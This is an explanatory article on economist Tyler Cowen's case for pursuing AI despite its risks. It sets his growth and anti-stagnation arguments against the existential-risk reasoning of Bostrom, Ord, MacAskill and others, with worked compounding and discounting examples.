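# Tyler Cowen on AI: Weighing Its Benefits and Dangers Against the Costs of Economic Stagnation

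## Who Tyler Cowen is and what the dispute is about

Tyler Cowen (born 1962) is an American economist at George Mason University in Virginia, where he heads the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours market-oriented policy. He and his colleague Alex Tabarrok have written the economics blog *Marginal Revolution* since 2003 and founded an online teaching platform of the same name, according to the Mercatus Center's *Tyler Cowen* page. He hosts an interview podcast, *Conversations with Tyler*, and has been a columnist for The Free Press, an American online newspaper, since 2025. He said in Sana's podcast interview *AI will change everything, just not all at once* that over two or three years he had moved two thirds of his effort from writing to talks, podcasts and mentoring, because he did not expect to match AI models as a writer for much longer.

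Cowen expects AI to bring slow economic gains and a good deal of upheaval, but he thinks societies should go ahead with it anyway. His central point is that they have no "ongoing stasis" option (Cowen 2023), because the calm of recent decades is ending whether or not anyone builds AI. In his view, a country that rejects AI would still face war, disease, public debt and slow growth, but without a tool that might have helped with all of them. He concludes that anyone who counts the dangers of AI must also count the dangers and losses of going without it.

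People who put risk first reply that losing control of AI by moving too fast would be permanent, so avoiding that matters more than avoiding a delay. If a society slows down and then finds that its worries were unfounded, it has lost some years of progress but can pick up where it left off.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes a colleague, Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. Gowers writes that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That figure is a thousandth of the world's population and doesn't count people not yet born.

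Cowen would not accept the sum, because he doubts that anybody can supply the probability that goes into it. His 2023 position was "radical agnosticism": every specific story about the far side of a radical technology is unlikely, the catastrophic ones included. Gowers, for his part, joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's new institute while saying that he did not know how worried he ought to be. One crux, then, is whether a number like 0.1% means anything here. Another is whether a delay really is recoverable. Cowen told Sana that over something like forty years AI-assisted bioscience could cure basically everything that kills people. If he is right, some of those who die during a pause would have lived, and no later burst of progress brings them back. (He did not draw that conclusion in the interview, but it follows from the forecast.)

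He also objects on political grounds that don't depend on growth rates. According to the summary of his 2023 EconTalk podcast appearance, which he posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he argued that people worried about AI needed a more convincing case and were too ready to reduce freedom and strengthen the state over a risk "far from certain".

Both camps include people who believe AI will be transformative. The journalist Matthew Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, reduces the risk-first thesis to two claims: AI capabilities will accelerate in a transformative way, and this has a nontrivial chance of ending in human extinction. He points out that the most worried and the most excited people agree on the first claim. Many of them expect far more from AI than Cowen does. The camps also share some intellectual influences. Rob Wiblin is a leading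 figure in effective altruism, a movement with many members who worry about AI catastrophe. He told Cowen in Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments* that Cowen had perhaps influenced him more than any other writer.

Cowen has not set out his whole view in one place. He developed it over fifteen years, in a 2011 book on stagnation, a 2018 book on the moral weight of growth, the March 2023 essay on existential risk, and a run of posts, columns and talks since. These pieces do not always use the same ideas. In the 2023 essay, Cowen uses "stasis" to mean two things, American dominance over much of the world and the absence of radical technological change, and he gives no growth figures. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, reports a May 2026 keynote in which Cowen forecast that AI would raise American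 growth from 2% to 2.5% a year, enough in his view to bring the national debt under control. The organisers' description of the talk, which New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) reproduces, calls AI the "plan A" for avoiding a fiscal crisis. Weighing the growth forecast against the extinction risk is a natural reconstruction for a reader of both books, but Cowen did not do that calculation in the 2023 essay.

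### Why the question is live in late 2026

AI now does work that people recently discussed as a future possibility. Cowen told Sana that the revolution in coding had already arrived, and that a memo that once took someone four hours now takes ten minutes with some polishing. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) write that the explosion in capabilities technologists predicted is already happening. They cite OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, a result about the equations that describe how fluids move.

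Economic forecasts now vary widely. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published scenarios in which output grows by 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% a year, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). An economy doubles in about 29 years at the lowest rate, about 13 at the middle rate and under five at the highest. Moll and Imas think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years and consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline.

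The people who build AI systems have joined the argument over how fast to develop them. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown of AI development in a 3,800-word essay, days after an employee quit over safety concerns. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) carries the New York Times report. A month earlier, a friend had asked Cowen what could stop or significantly slow the advance of AI, and Cowen answered "Not much" in his Free Press column.

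### Alignment, existential risk and transformative AI

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers and users intend. In the 2023 essay, Cowen favours constructive work on alignment, as with any other technology, and says he has funded some through Emergent Ventures, his grant programme at the Mercatus Center. He resists a *pause* or *slowdown*, a deliberate halt or delay in training or releasing more capable systems.

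*Existential risk* is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, such as a tyranny nobody could ever remove. (Gowers uses the shorthand "x-risk" more narrowly, for extinction by AI.) Cowen has never thought the AI version likely, though his reasons have changed. In an interview from before GPT-4's release, excerpted in The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, he said he had never been convinced that AI would rise up and destroy the world, because it did not interact with the physical world in a way that would let it do that, it did not think, and it was "a predictive language model". By the end of March 2023, with GPT-4 out, he was arguing instead from the limits of human foresight. The change was wise, because companies now sell models as agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, which weakens his earlier argument. His newer one still holds, since better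 models don't show that people can foresee where a radical technology leads.

*Transformative AI* is AI able to change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In July 2026, a group of leading economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, warned in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) that AI could bring a larger transformation than the Industrial Revolution in far less time. Cowen signed the statement, as Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) noted. This seems slightly at odds with what he told Sana, that AI is not quite the Industrial Revolution and that electricity, which took forty years to spread through the economy, may be the best comparison. But the statement describes only what AI "may" and "could" do, so signing it is compatible with that view.

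### Growth, compounding and the value of the future

*GDP per person* is the value of everything a country produces in a year divided by its population, and economists use it as a rough measure of average income. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, an article for the Journal of Economic Perspectives, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) writes that it has grown at a surprisingly steady rate of about 2% a year in the United States for 150 years. Growth at that rate for that long makes people roughly twenty times as rich.

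The multiple is so large because growth compounds, so each year's percentage also applies to what earlier years added. If income starts at 100 and grows at a rate *g*, after *t* years it is 100 × (1 + *g*)^*t*. At 2% a year it doubles in about 35 years, and at 2.5% in about 28. The table compares two economies that start out equal but have growth rates half a percentage point apart.

| Years | Income at 2% a year | Income at 2.5% a year | Lead of the faster economy |
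|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | none |
| 10 | 122 | 128 | 5% |
| 25 | 164 | 185 | 13% |
| 50 | 269 | 344 | 28% |
| 100 | 724 | 1,181 | 63% |

After ten years, a visitor might not notice the difference. After fifty, annual incomes in the faster-growing economy are about 28% higher, and the gap is still widening. This is why economists care about differences in growth that sound trivial to technologists. Ryan Bourne, who hosted a Cato Institute podcast on the July statement, said that many technologists talk of growth jumping to 10, 15 or 20%, while most economists would probably call an extra half a percentage point a big effect.

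GDP does miss some benefits, and Cowen points this out when people find his forecast too low. If AI yields a cure for pancreatic cancer, he told Sana, the price of the cure falls from infinity to some finite sum, and statisticians have no good way to turn that fall into a growth rate. So AI could add only half a point a year to growth and still greatly change how people live. The argument is fair, but the less the growth figures include, the less anyone can use them to check whether the benefits have arrived.

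*Opportunity cost* is the value of the best alternative that a choice rules out. A drug regulator who spends two more years on tests pays for salaries and laboratory work, but the greater loss may be to patients who would have taken a good drug in those two years, and no budget records that loss. Much of Cowen's position is this idea applied to a halt in AI. The idea also applies to racing ahead, which gives up whatever safety researchers would have learned with more time.

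Both costs fall largely in the future, and economists convert future amounts to present values by *discounting*. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which future benefits count for less than present ones. At a rate *r*, a benefit worth *B* in *t* years is worth *B* / (1 + *r*)^*t* today. At 3% a year, a dollar fifty years away counts for 23 cents now, and at 1% it counts for 61 cents. The usual justification is partly that people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them, and partly impatience, which many philosophers reject as a reason to care less about someone's welfare.

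A low discount rate gives the bottom rows of the table much more weight, so it suits a writer who cares about long-run growth. It also makes extinction a greater loss, because extinction would eliminate everything the later rows represent. The choice of discount rate cannot settle the dispute alone, because a low rate raises the stakes on both sides.

The last term is *total factor productivity*, or TFP, the part of output growth that more labour or capital does not explain. Economists find it by subtraction. In the standard version, where capital receives about a third of national income and labour the rest,

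TFP growth = output growth − ⅓ × capital growth − ⅔ × labour growth.

Say output grows by 3% in a year, while the stock of machines and buildings grows by 3% and hours worked by 1%. Capital accounts for one percentage point of the output growth and labour for about 0.7, which leaves TFP growth of about 1.3%. This remainder includes measurement errors as well as real progress, but it is the usual rough gauge of how fast technology improves.

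TFP also helps define *economic stagnation*, which here means a long period in which output per person and technology advance slowly, rather than hard times or zero growth. Cowen applies the term to the rich countries since about 1973. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution, a sharp critic of the July statement, shares the worry. He said on the Cato Institute podcast that stagnating growth had been the economic challenge of his entire career. The United States once grew at 3.5 or 4% a year, he said, and now grows at 2%, while Europe grows at perhaps half a percent. He seems to have meant total output, whose growth slows when population growth does, so his figures probably overstate the fall in growth per person. Jones's steady 2% is a harder problem for claims of stagnation, because a long-run average like that shows no obvious break.

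## Stagnation as a cost and growth as a moral priority, 2011 to 2018

In *The Great Stagnation*, a short book from January 2011, Cowen identified a break in income growth by looking at median family income rather than the average. In *Median-itis and The Great Stagnation*, a blog post defending the book, Cowen (2011) wrote that median family income after inflation more than doubled between 1947 and 1973, then rose by 22% over the next 31 years. Annual growth therefore fell from about 2.7% to about 0.6%.

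He argued that growth had slowed because America had used up its "low-hanging fruit", the easy gains that a country can take only once: cheap land, bright children who had never had much schooling, and a run of big inventions.

The argument about schooling is the most convincing. Even the economist David Henderson, in a mostly unfriendly review published by the Cato Institute, found it more persuasive than the rest. In 1900, only 6.4% of Americans of high-school age graduated. By the late 1960s the figure had reached 80%, a rise that no reform can repeat, and it has since slipped to about 74%.

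Cowen's argument is weaker on land. Henderson complained that Cowen gave no data on it, and found that rents fell from between 6% and 8% of national income in the first decade of the twentieth century to 2.2% in 2009. If scarce land were holding the economy back, landowners' share should have risen.

Cowen cited the physicist Jonathan Huebner's count of innovations per person worldwide, which peaked in 1873 and later fell by about 60%. Henderson pointed out that the population had quadrupled in the meantime, so the number of innovations each year had risen by 60%. Everyone can use the same invention at once, so the total seems the better measure. Cowen also cited Charles Jones's estimate that 80% of growth from 1950 to 1993 came from ideas people had already discovered, which is better evidence for his case than Huebner's count.

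### A slowdown or a redistribution?

Econlib (2011), an economics site, suggested that the Great Stagnation was really a "Great Redistribution", because average income held up fairly well after 1973. If a country runs out of easy gains, growth in average income should slow along with growth in median income.

The sociologist Lane Kenworthy's figures, in Asymptosis' *It's Not the Innovation, It's the Distribution. Lane Kenworthy on Tyler Cowen*, show how much of the slowdown in median family income growth came from slower growth in the whole economy. GDP per family grew by 2.6% a year from 1947 to 1973 and by 1.7% from then until 2007, while median family income growth fell from 2.7% to 0.7%. The slowdown in the whole economy accounts for 0.9 of that two-point fall. The other 1.1 points arose because the typical family fell behind the average, which the loss of low-hanging fruit does not explain.

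The same figures cast doubt on one of the book's estimates. Cowen wrote that the median family would earn over $90,000, rather than about $64,000, if its income had kept growing at the early post-war rate. At that rate, 2.7%, it would have earned about $126,000. It would have earned roughly $90,000 if its income had only kept up with GDP per family after 1973. The gap between $64,000 and $90,000 therefore reflects median income falling behind GDP per family, which is the part of the loss his theory explains least well.

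Cowen replied that the book was about living standards in the average household, and that the total amount of innovation "remains quite high". He complained that the benefits of recent inventions had spread less widely than those of earlier ones. The median American, for example, didn't own a Kindle. That is a reasonable position, but it differs from saying that inventions have run out. By this standard, even an impressive technology can do little to end the stagnation if its benefits don't reach the average household.

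Another Econlib post noted that median income worldwide had done well over the same decades. Cowen later called the world "the relevant moral unit" when defending his 2018 book, which makes the American median an odd basis for a thesis.

### Could the figures be wrong?

Russ Roberts, then Cowen's colleague at George Mason, doubted that the median measured what Cowen wanted it to. In *The Great Stagnation?*, Roberts (2011) argued that the surge in divorce in the 1970s split many households in two, with one often headed by a woman who had not expected to work. That pulls the median down even if nobody's pay falls. He preferred studies that follow the same people over time, which show children becoming much better off than their parents, with the biggest gains among the poorest. Cowen answered that adjusting for household size made little difference. Roberts replied that he meant the number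 and kind of households, and his argument seems stronger.

They also disagreed about how well inflation is measured. If statisticians overlook improvements in quality, they overstate price rises and understate real income. Roberts cited Mark Bils's estimate that official figures had missed almost two percentage points a year of quality growth in durable goods since 1988. Cowen replied that price indexes used to be even worse, so correcting them would raise growth before 1973 more than growth since. Durables are also a small part of household spending, so Bils's correction would close only a little of the gap.

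Free digital services are the most popular example of growth that the statistics miss. Cowen estimated that the unpriced parts of the internet give people a one-time gain worth about 2% of income, perhaps 3% or 4%, rather than extra growth every year. Adding 4% to the median family's income would turn a rise of 22% into one of 27%, still far short of doubling. His estimate could be too low, but it would have to be many times too low for free services to make up for the slow growth since 1973.

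Cowen thought his critics were avoiding the stronger evidence, total factor productivity (TFP), which doesn't depend on divorce or on who receives the income. Macro Market Musings (2011), a blog whose author had been sceptical of the book, was "far less skeptical" after plotting TFP. A reader then added average growth rates, citing the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the economic historian Alexander Field. The last column of the table compounds each rate over its period.

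| Period | TFP growth per year | Total rise over the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1892–1919 | 1.1% | 34% |
| 1919–1929 | 2.0% | 22% |
| 1929–1941 | 2.8% | 39% |
| 1941–1948 | 0.5% | 4% |
| 1948–1973 | 1.9% | 60% |
| 1973–1995 | 0.5% | 12% |
| 1995–2005 | 1.5% | 16% |

If total factor productivity had kept growing at 1.9% a year after 1973, the American economy would have produced about 36% more in 1995 from the same labour and capital. This shortfall is the best evidence in the debate that something went wrong, though productivity is hard to measure in services, which make up much of the economy.

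The table also shows how much depends on the choice of years. In a 2011 debate that Worth magazine covered, Cowen said that America was producing new ideas at about a sixth of its rate in the 1920s and 1930s. That is roughly right for 1973 to 1995 but far too low for the decade after. Slow periods have ended before. TFP growth was sluggish from 1892 to 1919, then rose sharply when manufacturers electrified their factories, a process that had begun in the 1880s. Cowen expected a similar recovery, and wrote in 2011 that the technological plateau would not last forever.

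Cowen kept to his diagnosis of stagnation for years. When Dwarkesh Patel asked him on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2020 whether innovative technology companies had changed his mind, he said "Not at all", because the stagnation was mostly in education, healthcare and government. He was more hopeful about biomedicine. In *Was the Great Stagnation originally a problem of human capital?*, Cowen (2024) was still looking for the cause of a slowdown that had, for the most part, persisted for more than forty years.

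### More researchers, fewer ideas from each

Why would growth slow when more people than ever work in research? Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb gave the best-known answer in their 2020 article *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They treat growth as the product of two things:

growth rate = research effort × research productivity.

If research effort rises and growth does not, each researcher must be contributing less. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that American research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. That is a decline of more than 5% a year, so the country has to double its research effort about every thirteen years to keep growth constant. Maintaining the regular doubling of transistors on a computer chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

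In their 2019 paper *Is the Rate of Scientific Progress Slowing Down?*, Cowen and Ben Southwood looked at a wider range of measures, including patents, crop yields and life expectancy, and concluded that scientific progress was slowing.

These findings help reconcile Jones's steady 2% growth with Cowen's stagnation. Income per person can keep growing at the old pace while ideas get harder to find, as long as a country keeps adding researchers. A country whose population has stopped growing cannot add researchers indefinitely, which is one reason economists are so interested in machines that can do research.

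### The argument of Stubborn Attachments

In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), Cowen asked how much the slowdown in growth matters. He wrote this work of moral philosophy on and off for about twenty years, and summarised it in the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the collected text of an online symposium on the book.

Cowen starts with what economists call the aggregation problem. Nearly every policy helps some people and hurts others, and there is no agreed way to weigh one group against the other. He looks for cases so lopsided that the weights hardly matter. For virtually everyone, Denmark today is a better place to live than Denmark in 1930. He told Wiblin that if living standards are three to five times higher in one society than in another, the richer one is obviously better, and that where people choose to migrate supports this. So even if most policies are hard to rank,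 we can favour the ones that lead to a much richer society.

By wealth, Cowen means more than GDP. In extracts from *Stubborn Attachments* on sive.rs, he defines "Wealth Plus" as the total value a society produces over a period, including leisure time, work in the home and the natural environment as well as the usual goods and services. A country cannot raise its Wealth Plus by working everyone to exhaustion or poisoning its rivers. A review on Saverocity objected that this only shifts the moral argument to how Wealth Plus should be calculated. The objection holds when two futures are close in wealth, but it matters less when one is several times richer.

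Cowen borrowed the idea of the *Crusonia plant* from the economist Frank Knight. This imaginary crop replants itself and yields more every year, so anyone patient should prefer it to a lovely plant that dies in a month. Cowen thinks a well-run economy is the closest real equivalent, because people build on old ideas and seldom lose them.

### Why he won't discount the future

The plant is worth little to someone who discounts the future heavily. At 5% a year, one death today counts for as much as a billion deaths 425 years from now. Cowen finds results like this absurd. He argues that if living far away is no reason to care less about people, living later isn't either. He imagines astronauts who travel at close to the speed of light and return in the distant future having aged very little, and asks whether we should take less care of them because their ship is faster.

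Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit had made the case in detail in a 1992 essay, *Against the Social Discount Rate*. They went through the usual reasons for discounting and argued that each concerns something that is only correlated with time. Distant benefits are often uncertain, for instance, but we should then discount them for their uncertainty. The argument that future people will be richer is about wealth, and if they turned out to be poorer, the same reasoning would require counting their dollars for more.

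So a zero discount rate on wellbeing does not mean a zero discount rate on money. Economists often write the relation as

*r* = *δ* + *γg*,

where *r* is the discount rate on consumption, *δ* is pure impatience, *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person and *γ* sets how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Cowen wants *δ* to be about zero. With *γ* at 1 and growth at 2%, an extra dollar for our descendants would still lose 2% of its weight each year. Cowen accepts discounting for financial flows, such as a company's investments, but he puts less stress on this than on the equal standing of future people.

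### What compounding does

The discount rate can change which policy someone should choose. A reform that raised growth from 2% to 2.1% for a century would produce extra income equal to about 21 years of today's income without discounting, but slightly less than one year's at a 5% discount rate. Given a choice between the reform and a one-off windfall equal to two years' income, someone who discounts at 5% should take the windfall, and someone who doesn't discount should take the reform.

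In the book, Cowen imagines that the American economy had grown by one percentage point less each year between 1870 and 1990. According to Eccleston, a reader who quotes the passage, Cowen concludes that the United States in 1990 "would be no richer than the Mexico of 1990". Over 120 years, a gap of one percentage point compounds to a factor of about 3.3 (1.01^120), so Americans would have had less than a third of their actual income. The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates put American income per person in 1990 at a little under four times Mexico's. The slower-growing America would therefore have been only somewhat richer than Mexico, which roughly supports Cowen's conclusion.

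The example assumes a lasting change in the growth *rate*, though, and most policies have more modest effects. A better tax system might make a country 5% richer but leave it growing at the old pace. That gain can last for centuries, but it stays at 5%. Cowen told Wiblin that regions that prospered several hundred years ago still tend to do better today, which is good evidence that gains persist but not that they keep growing. How his argument applies to a policy therefore depends on whether the policy permanently raises the growth rate or provides a one-time increase in income.

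### Rights, stability and other limits

Cowen believes the pursuit of growth must respect some human rights, which he treats as absolute or nearly so. For example, he says torturing and killing innocent babies would be wrong even if it raised long-run growth. He doesn't specify which rights these are and calls the idea a placeholder. Within those limits, he would redistribute money only as far as it helps growth, and he wants governments to spend less on the old and more on the young.

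Cowen had written that a new life makes up for some of the value of a lost one, at least in terms of utility. The philosopher Agnes Callard objected that one human being cannot replace another at all. Her view is closer to how most people think. But if Cowen is even partly right, the deaths that faster medical progress would have prevented are a smaller loss, which weakens a case he might otherwise make for AI.

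His other limit is stability. He wants to maximise *sustainable* growth, and the book lists making civilisation more stable as one of its main questions. He cites a database of sixty civilisations that lasted 403 years on average, though those since the fall of Rome averaged only about 305. He told Wiblin that earlier drafts had much more on existential risk. He cut that material because other writers had covered the subject, but he never rejected the ideas.

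Cowen acknowledges another weak point in his argument, that progress may be temporary. If gains tend to reverse over time, there is no Crusonia plant. He answers that even with a 37% chance of decline and a 63% chance of progress, progress would still dominate the expected value.

### Does more income keep making life better?

Joshua Kim, who teaches at Dartmouth, raised the most practical objection in the Cato Unbound symposium. He argued that our grandchildren will be much richer than us even with mediocre policies, and asked why we shouldn't share more of the wealth now. He has a point if extra money matters less as people get richer.

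A common assumption is that each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. In the earlier example, the reform that added a tenth of a point to growth for a century was worth 21 extra years of today's income in plain dollars. Measured by wellbeing under this assumption, it is worth about the same as doubling everyone's income for seven years. That is a third of the original figure, but still a lot for such a small change.

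Cowen argues that surveys understate what wealth does for people. Kenyans report being about as satisfied with their health as people in healthier countries, and he thinks this is because they have lower expectations. He adds that surveys leave out everyone who died for lack of a medicine that a richer world would have invented. He is right about both, but neither point does much to show how much people gain when an already rich country gets richer. The best evidence on that is a 2023 study by Matthew Killingsworth, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers, who found that happiness keeps rising with income for most Americans and levels off at around $100,000 only for an unhappy minority. But they compared richer and poorer people at one time, so their result may partly reflect the happiness people get from being richer than others, which doesn't increase when everyone's income rises together.

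Cowen concedes that a utilitarian has "good but still modest reasons" to want more wealth beyond a comfortable level. His stronger case is pluralist. It holds that creativity, discovery and kinder workplaces matter for their own sake, and that richer societies have more of them. When Wiblin asked whether technology could make human life a hundred or a thousand times better, Cowen guessed that it could become "twice as good and quite a bit longer". At 2% growth, income would rise about a millionfold in 700 years. If that only makes life twice as good, most of the compound growth in his argument would not improve anyone's wellbeing.

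### Growth or survival

Wiblin's main challenge was to ask why, if future people count as much as we do, we should work on raising the growth rate rather than on keeping it from falling to zero. Cowen answered that the two usually go together. Poor countries get conquered, and a United States that stopped growing would have less money for defence and for the science that might stop an asteroid. Wiblin replied that this justified enough growth, not as much as possible. Cowen responded that America, then growing at 2.7% in a strong recovery, was nowhere near growing too fast.

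When growth and survival do conflict, the extinction risk worth accepting for faster growth depends largely on how long civilisation would otherwise last. Suppose a policy brings all future progress forward by one year, and living standards eventually level off. The gain is then about one extra year at the final level. That gain justifies an added extinction risk of at most about 1 in 800 if civilisation has 800 years left, or about one in a million if it has a million years left. (Nick Bostrom had made a similar comparison in 2003, with far longer horizons.) The length of the future would matter much less if wellbeing kept growing forever, but Cowen's guess of "twice as good" suggests that wellbeing will stop growing.

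Cowen told Patel that his argument needs a time horizon that is neither too long nor too short. Growth needs time to compound, but if there is too long a future to protect, "you just care about safety". Cowen doesn't expect civilisation to last that long, because he thinks war with ever cheaper weapons will eventually end it and doubts that people will ever settle other planets in large numbers.

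His estimates of how long that will take vary widely. He told Patel that he had once suggested another 700 or 800 years, half as a joke. He told Wiblin that the most likely future was "centuries" but not 50,000 years, and that there was at least a 10% chance of the world falling back into something like *Mad Max* within a thousand years. If that risk were 10% per thousand years and stayed constant, collapse would take about 9,500 years on average. Using the half-joking figure instead makes a large difference to the choice between growth and safety. By the calculation above, someone who expects 9,500 years should accept less than a tenth as much extinction risk for a year of progress as someone who expects 800.

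Pessimism is also a strange reason to reject caution because, as Wiblin pointed out, if war is likely to end civilisation within a few centuries, there should be a lot of risk to reduce. Cowen agreed that people should work on preventing nuclear war and called it "always the number one issue". But he doubted that most people could do anything useful about it, whereas many could help the economy grow.

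Eli Dourado, another contributor to the symposium, tested how much risk Cowen would take with civilisation by proposing a gamble with an even chance of tripling the world's wealth or destroying everything. Cowen (2019) replied in *Replies on Civilization, Existential Risks, and Utility* that he would refuse to play double or nothing with the galaxy at odds of 51 to 49, and that he puts special weight on how bad extinction would be. That bet is easier to refuse than Dourado's, because it raises the expected value by only 2%, compared with 50% for Dourado's. Cowen admitted that the book offers no solution when growth and safety conflict, and said that his arguments apply best to outcomes within current growth trajectories. An AI boom with growth of 15% a year would be far outside them, so the book gives less support for racing towards one than its enthusiasm for growth might suggest.

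Some of what he told Wiblin does anticipate his later view of AI. He said that even if a low-technology world of "hobbits" would be safe from nuclear war, we couldn't get there without brutal totalitarian rule, which might bring on the war. "We can't just slam the brakes on the car", he said. But when Wiblin asked about genetic engineering, which might matter more than nuclear weapons, Cowen was more cautious. He thought people should probably be "more worried than cheering", since the world was already on a fairly good path. He did not expect regulation to prevent the bad uses, because parents would go abroad or to the black market.

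## Why others put safety before speed, 2003 to 2022

The philosopher Nick Bostrom agreed that delay causes large losses and tried to measure them. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he estimated how many people could live around other stars if humanity had the technology to settle there. As long as that technology is delayed, those people don't exist.

His sum covers the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and has roughly 10^13 stars. He supposed that an advanced civilisation could use each star to power computers performing 10^42 operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10^17. That allows

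10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38 minds at once.

If each mind lives for about a century, a century's delay means 10^38 fewer lives, which Bostrom converted to about 10^29 for each second of delay. For readers who doubt that a simulated mind is a person, he repeated the calculation with ten billion biological humans around each star and still found a loss of more than ten trillion lives a second.

Bostrom concluded from this that safety should come before speed, although the argument seems to favor the fastest possible progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people today could change the date of settlement by years or decades at most. Suppose the settled future lasts a billion years and is equally good throughout. A year's delay then loses a billionth of its value. Cutting the chance of losing it all by one percentage point saves a hundredth of its value, or ten million times as much.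 This is why Bostrom claimed that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

The size of the future population doesn't affect this comparison, because a larger population makes delay and extinction worse in the same proportion. The result depends on how long the future lasts. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of eight years on Cowen's 800-year horizon and 95 years on his 9,500-year horizon. Even a fairly short future can therefore justify some delay for safety, provided that the delay cuts the risk by that much.

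### What Bostrom had to assume

Bostrom's argument depends on the future being very long and on possible people counting as much as living ones. It also depends on judging actions by expected value, the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability, even when the probability is tiny. Finally, people must be able to lower the risk, and the world they save must last.

Cowen agrees with him about discounting, and in 2018 he mostly agreed about possible people too. He told Wiblin on Conversations with Tyler that he would add up wellbeing across different future populations, within limits set by rights. They discussed a puzzle from Derek Parfit about burying nuclear waste that kills people many generations later. The burial also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the victims would never have existed without it, and no particular person is worse off. Cowen still thought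 the burial was wrong, because the people who would have lived instead would have had better lives overall.

Bostrom's conclusion is much weaker for anyone who rejects that reasoning and cares only about people who exist or will exist anyway. For them, he wrote, extinction would mostly mean the loss of about forty years of life for each of the six billion people then alive, which is terrible but roughly comparable to world poverty or disease. He added that some living people might survive to enjoy very long, good lives if the technology came soon enough, and he thought it unreasonable to put the chance below about 1%. Living people therefore have a strong interest in speed, since they could die of old age first. Bostrom returned to this trade-off in a 2026 paper on timing.

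### Ord's estimates

Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, estimated the size of the risk in his book *The Precipice* (2020), something Bostrom had not done in his paper. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. He discussed this figure in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview for 80,000 Hours, the careers charity where Wiblin worked. Ord thought AI was the largest danger, at one in ten. He gave engineered pandemics one in thirty, nuclear war one in a thousand and all natural risks together one in ten thousand.

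These were personal judgements, and Ord warned that the numbers were only meant to show "the right order of magnitude", a caveat quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*. He thought there was roughly an even chance that AI would outperform people at almost every task within the century, so his one-in-ten estimate implies about a one-in-five chance of catastrophe if it did. He was writing more than two years before ChatGPT. Progress since then has made his even chance of such AI look low, but it has not settled how likely catastrophe would be if that AI were built.

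If Ord's one-in-ten estimate was even roughly right, the case for safety doesn't depend on tiny probabilities, because cutting that risk by a tenth would lower it by one percentage point.

### Betting everything on the expected value

Cowen's deepest objection is to always choosing the option with the highest expected value. In July 2022 he raised it with William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022). He offered MacAskill the double-or-nothing bet that he himself had refused in 2019, again at odds of 51 to 49. Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to effective altruism whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed that November, had told Cowen he would accept it.

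MacAskill wanted better odds, so Cowen offered him a 90 percent chance of doubling the value of everything that exists and a 10 percent chance of destroying it, played 200 times. Each round multiplies the expected value by 1.8, so someone who cares only about expected value should keep playing. After 200 rounds, the expected value is about 10^51 times what it was at the start, but the chance that anything still exists is less than one in a billion.

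Cowen thinks this kind of reasoning works for mid-sized questions, such as whether rent control does any good, but fails for the very largest. MacAskill found this distinction ad hoc. Almost everyone would rather save ten lives than one, so would the reasoning start to fail at a thousand lives, a million or a billion? Cowen did not offer a cut-off, and it is hard to see how he could defend one.

MacAskill gave a more practical answer in his August 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, arguing that extinction risks are not tiny. He conceded that philosophers have no good theory for tiny chances of enormous payoffs, because every rule that avoids chasing them has some other unacceptable result. But he put the chance of extinction from engineered pandemics this century at about 0.5%, similar to a person's lifetime chance of dying in a car crash. People wear seatbelts even on a one-mile drive, when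 the chance of death is around one in 300 million.

That answer works for the total risk, but one donor or researcher may change that risk only slightly. MacAskill replied that we should judge the whole group's effort, as we do with a protest march. This seems right, because if a thousand people can together reduce a risk by a worthwhile amount, it would be odd to tell each of them that taking part is irrational.

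A person who refuses to bet the world on a larger expected payoff also has a reason to be careful with any technology that offers a similar gamble. Cowen's objection therefore weakens Bostrom's method more than his advice.

### When stagnation is itself the danger

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill partly agreed with Cowen. He argued that ideas are getting harder to find and that the world cannot keep adding researchers to compensate, because population will probably level off at around 11 billion and only a limited share of people can do research. He told 80,000 Hours that, on standard models, the world gets about another century's worth of progress at the present pace before growth fades. In the book he put the chance of stagnation this century at one in three, but by the time of the interview he thought that was "a little high".

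The philosopher Eric Schliesser complained in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) that the argument treats stagnation as inevitable, though its estimated chance was only one in three.

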